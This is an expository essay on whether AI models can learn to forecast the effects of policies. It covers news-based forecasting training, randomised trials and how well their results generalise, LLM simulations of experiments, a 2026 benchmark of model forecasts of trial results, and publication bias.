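*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids leaked answers by asking about events that have not happened yet. Every evening, the system collects about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. Three small language models search the web and make forecasts. The next evening, the system looks up the results and trains the models on them, using negative squared error as the reward. Over eight days of training, the accuracy and calibration of all three models generally improved.

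Searching the web lets a model practise finding evidence, which Turtel's model could not do. But the model can also find prediction markets, where people bet on events, and copy their odds. Han and colleagues left these sites accessible and say the sites' influence still needs study.

On an average day, the system found no answer to 36% of the questions it looked up, and it discarded those questions. Some websites were slow to publish, and some events were postponed or cancelled. An AI system trained on the remaining questions therefore learns mostly from events that finish on schedule.

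### Why a good forecaster may not know what a decision does

A question about an event asks for one probability, which combines what people will decide with what their decision will do. If a is a decision and y is the event, the forecast is

P(y) = P(a) × P(y | a) + P(not a) × P(y | not a)

Suppose the question is whether landlords in a city will evict more than 500 families this winter. The council is about to vote on a rent subsidy, and three forecasters agree that the subsidy has a 60% chance of passing.

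| Forecaster's view of the subsidy | Chance if it passes | Chance if it fails | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prevents evictions | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| It makes no difference | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| It leads to more evictions | 40% | 20% | 32% |

All three answer 32%, so they earn the same reward whatever happens. Asking questions after the vote would distinguish them, but councils may pass subsidies mainly when evictions are already rising, which would confound the comparison. A model can also improve its score by learning how councils vote, without learning anything about tenants.

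Most of these questions contain very little information about people. Examples from FutureWorld include the highest temperature in Dallas, the price of hogs in China, a Japanese football match and the words Google will use on an earnings call. FutureWorld's filter keeps only questions about meaningful outcomes, but it also removes sensitive topics, which may include some of the worst things that happen to people. Even the eviction question records only whether a total passed 500, not where the families went.

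The wait for outcomes is also short. FutureWorld's training questions are settled the next day, and those in Future-as-Label within days or weeks, so neither could include a child's later schooling after an eviction. Training on news can teach a system to give honest probabilities, which it would also need when forecasting the effects of decisions, but it has to learn about those effects from other records.

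### What a randomised trial adds

Randomised trials avoid confounding because a lottery decides who gets help, so those who get it and those who do not are alike on average, even in ways that aren't recorded. If an employment office gives a training course to 500 of 1,000 jobseekers by lottery, and 55% of those 500 find work compared with 50% of the rest, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points.

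That estimate is still subject to chance, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 11. The trial also yields only one average effect from 1,000 people, so an archive of trials has far fewer labels than participants.

To compare trials that measured different things, researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies between people. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 50%, the SD is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 5 points is 0.1 SD.

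Randomisation makes an estimate reliable for the people in the trial, but the effect may be different elsewhere. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) measured how far results vary between studies of the same kind of development programme. It used trials and other evaluations collected by an organisation that its author, the economist Eva Vivalt, founded. According to *Generalisability*, a guide to trial design, the data contained 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme. A prediction based on a similar study got the direction of the effect right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error in the predicted size was about 249%.

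A simple model makes sense of such figures. Each place i has its own true effect θᵢ, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ:

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

If μ is 0.10 SD and τ is 0.25 SD, the programme helps on average but harms people in 34% of places. More trials would improve the estimate of μ but would not reduce τ. In Vivalt's 2019 talk of the same title, which used a draft of the analysis, sampling error accounted for only 9% of the variation between results. Most of the rest presumably reflects real differences in the programmes, the people and the places.

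Results carry over much better for some programmes than for others. The draft analysis could predict the direction of an effect at least 90% of the time for only a few pairs of programme and outcome, such as bed nets and malaria, or conditional cash payments and school enrolment. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, it did only slightly better than chance. The published paper found that programmes had smaller effects when governments ran them than when academics or charities did, even after allowing for sample size. A model trained mostly on charities' pilots would therefore tend to overestimate the effects of government-run programmes.

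### One bus pass, two towns

Recording the condition that a policy's effect depends on can make the result usable elsewhere. In an invented example, Milltown and Hillford replace jobseekers' cash travel allowance with a free bus pass. The pass helps people who live near a bus stop, but those who live farther away lose money they needed for petrol.

| Jobseekers | In work with allowance | In work with pass | Effect | Share in Milltown | Share in Hillford |
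|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a bus stop | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 80% | 20% |
| Far from one | 30% | 25% | −5 points | 20% | 80% |

A trial in Milltown finds an average effect of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points. A system that learns only this average will recommend the pass to Hillford, where the effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points. If the Milltown record also includes the effect by distance from a bus stop, anyone who knows where Hillford's jobseekers live can calculate the −2 before the town introduces the pass.

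The calculation assumes that the two groups respond the same way in both towns. If Hillford's buses run once an hour, the 10-point figure will be wrong there. The calculation also needs a large trial. With 1,000 people in Milltown, only 200 live far from a stop, and the prediction for Hillford has a standard error of about 5 points, so the trial could not show that the pass would do harm there.

Archives often lack such details. Vivalt says in her talk that her team coded the characteristics of programmes and samples but frequently found too few entries to use.

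### Asking language models to predict experiments

Language models are trained on text about many programmes and places, so they might fill some of these gaps. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), using 70 survey experiments in the United States with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond to each version of a survey. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

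A high correlation means a model is good at ranking effects, but not necessarily at judging their size. A model whose predictions were all ten times the true effects would still have a correlation of 1. Survey answers are also easier to obtain than data on changes in people's lives.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used language models to predict the results of experiments on real-world behaviour. *The AI interviewer* reports that they were about 78% accurate on 276 experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes what seems to be a larger version of the study, with the same accuracy on 319 published experiments but worse results for gender and non-Western settings. Because the experiments were published, some of their results may have been in the models' training data.

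*The AI interviewer* also describes a test in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is a difference in effect between groups, such as between jobseekers who live near a bus stop and those who live far from one. Models of that generation were therefore weakest at predicting these differences, which someone would need to know to move a policy from Milltown to Hillford.

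Researchers have also fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social-science experiments, which made the models better at simulating the results of other experiments.

However, realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects. Suppose a woman would rate a climate policy 60 out of 100 without a persuasive message and 62 with one. A simulation that predicts 50 and 52 is wrong by 10 points each time but gets the effect right. One that predicts 61 and 60 is much closer to her answers but gets the direction of the effect wrong.

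In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found this problem in data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment with 11 climate messages. Three small language models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the models' errors in estimating the messages' effects were about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Giving the models examples of similar people's answers brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones, but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

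The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action. In one model's simulations the correlation was 0.39, which overstated the link between belief and action. A developer who tested a simulator only on attitudes could easily miss this error.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test on simulated groups in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They had copies of GPT-4o discuss foreign-policy choices, either as equals or as advisers to a leader, and tested three treatments, such as describing an outcome as lives lost instead of lives saved. The effects went in the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. Guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human results also dated from 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4o,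 so the model's training data may have included them. Zhu and colleagues recommend such simulations for choosing which treatments to test on people, a use that can tolerate some errors.

### Forecasting trials before their results are public

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tests them on 1,459 effects from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026. Most of the papers are randomised trials, and the outcomes include employment, learning and health behaviour, which are much closer to welfare than hog prices are. The models forecast the size of each effect from the researchers' preregistered plans, without web access.

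To limit leakage, Vivalt had each model forecast only results released after its training data ended. She also searched for earlier disclosures in seminar abstracts, slides and news reports, and excluded a whole paper if any of its results had appeared. She told the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none from the papers she kept but some from the papers she had excluded, which suggests that this check works at least some of the time.

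The table shows the mean squared error, in SD units, for the 21 papers released since May 2026.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero effect every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 50%. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the trials. The models' uncertainty estimates were also roughly right. For every model except GPT-5.1, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%.

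Leakage does not easily explain these results. When Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample, the model's remaining forecasts were still more accurate than using the average of the other papers as the forecast. Some registered plans included results from small pilots, which would make forecasting easier, but leaving those papers out raised Astra's error only to 0.023.

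A comparison with the 2020 data is less decisive because the effects in the older studies were larger, which left more room for error. Predicting each older study from others of the same kind gives a mean squared error of 0.095, more than four times Astra's. After Vivalt rescaled the older effects to match the newer ones, the error fell to 0.035, and the difference from Astra was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12).

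The sample also contained relatively few harmful effects, so a model can score well by predicting small benefits nearly everywhere. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that the model would recognise a programme that hurts people. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans, perhaps because fuller descriptions help, as recording the bus stops did, or because those studies were easier to predict.

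A developer could combine the two approaches by hiding trial results, as Turtel and colleagues hid later news, and rewarding a model for forecasting them. Each label would then be the effect of a decision, which news questions do not provide. The difficulty is finding enough recent trials, since Vivalt found only 39 suitable papers from 2026 before her final checks. Thousands of older trials exist, but many of them are probably covered in current models' training data, and a model would learn nothing from predicting results it has memorized.

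### Missing trials and missing years

Archives of trials also overrepresent success. *Generalisability* describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared trials of "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter that encourage people to take something up. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American organisations that run nudges for governments. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small trials.

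Selective publication can produce a gap like this even when every trial is run and reported honestly. Suppose a letter's true effect is to raise take-up by 1 percentage point, each trial has a standard error of 2 points, and journals publish only statistically significant gains. A trial then needs an estimate of at least 3.9 points to be published. About 7% of trials would meet that threshold, and their estimates would average 4.8 points. A system trained on the published trials would predict nearly five times the true effect.

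When researchers register a plan in advance, readers can at least see which results are missing. Vivalt's 2026 project drew 14,103 questions from the plans behind 39 papers and could match 5,307 of them to reported results. Many of the others may have failed to match for harmless reasons, such as a slightly different definition, but an outcome that researchers planned to measure and then left out of the paper has no label.

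Even a published effect can be ambiguous, because it may describe everyone who was offered help or only those who accepted. If only 10% accept, an effect of 90 points on those who accept is an effect of 9 points on everyone offered help. In a post on the World Bank's blog, Vivalt reports that 45% of the studies her team coded stated explicitly which of the two they meant. The share rose to about 90% when the coders also counted papers where a reader could work it out.

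The length of follow-up can reverse a label. Suppose a training course lowers employment by 5 percentage points after six months, because it keeps people busy, but raises it by 8 points after three years. If the trial ends at six months, the archive will record the course as harmful. The chatbot trials that measured loneliness over a few weeks could have missed a similar reversal in either direction.

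Some decisions will never be tested in a randomized trial. No ethics board would let a hospital choose at random which patients to take off life support, and a country cannot try two constitutions at once. Researchers can sometimes use random assignment that happens for other reasons, as when courts assign defendants to stricter or more lenient judges, but they usually have to compare places that chose different policies.

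Two of the 39 papers in Vivalt's 2026 collection do this, for school phone bans and for limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. They compare changes over time, so if test scores rise by 3 points in schools that ban phones and by 2 points in schools that do not, the estimated effect of the ban is 1 point. This estimate is correct only if scores in both groups would have risen equally without the ban, but a school that bans phones may well make other changes in the same year.
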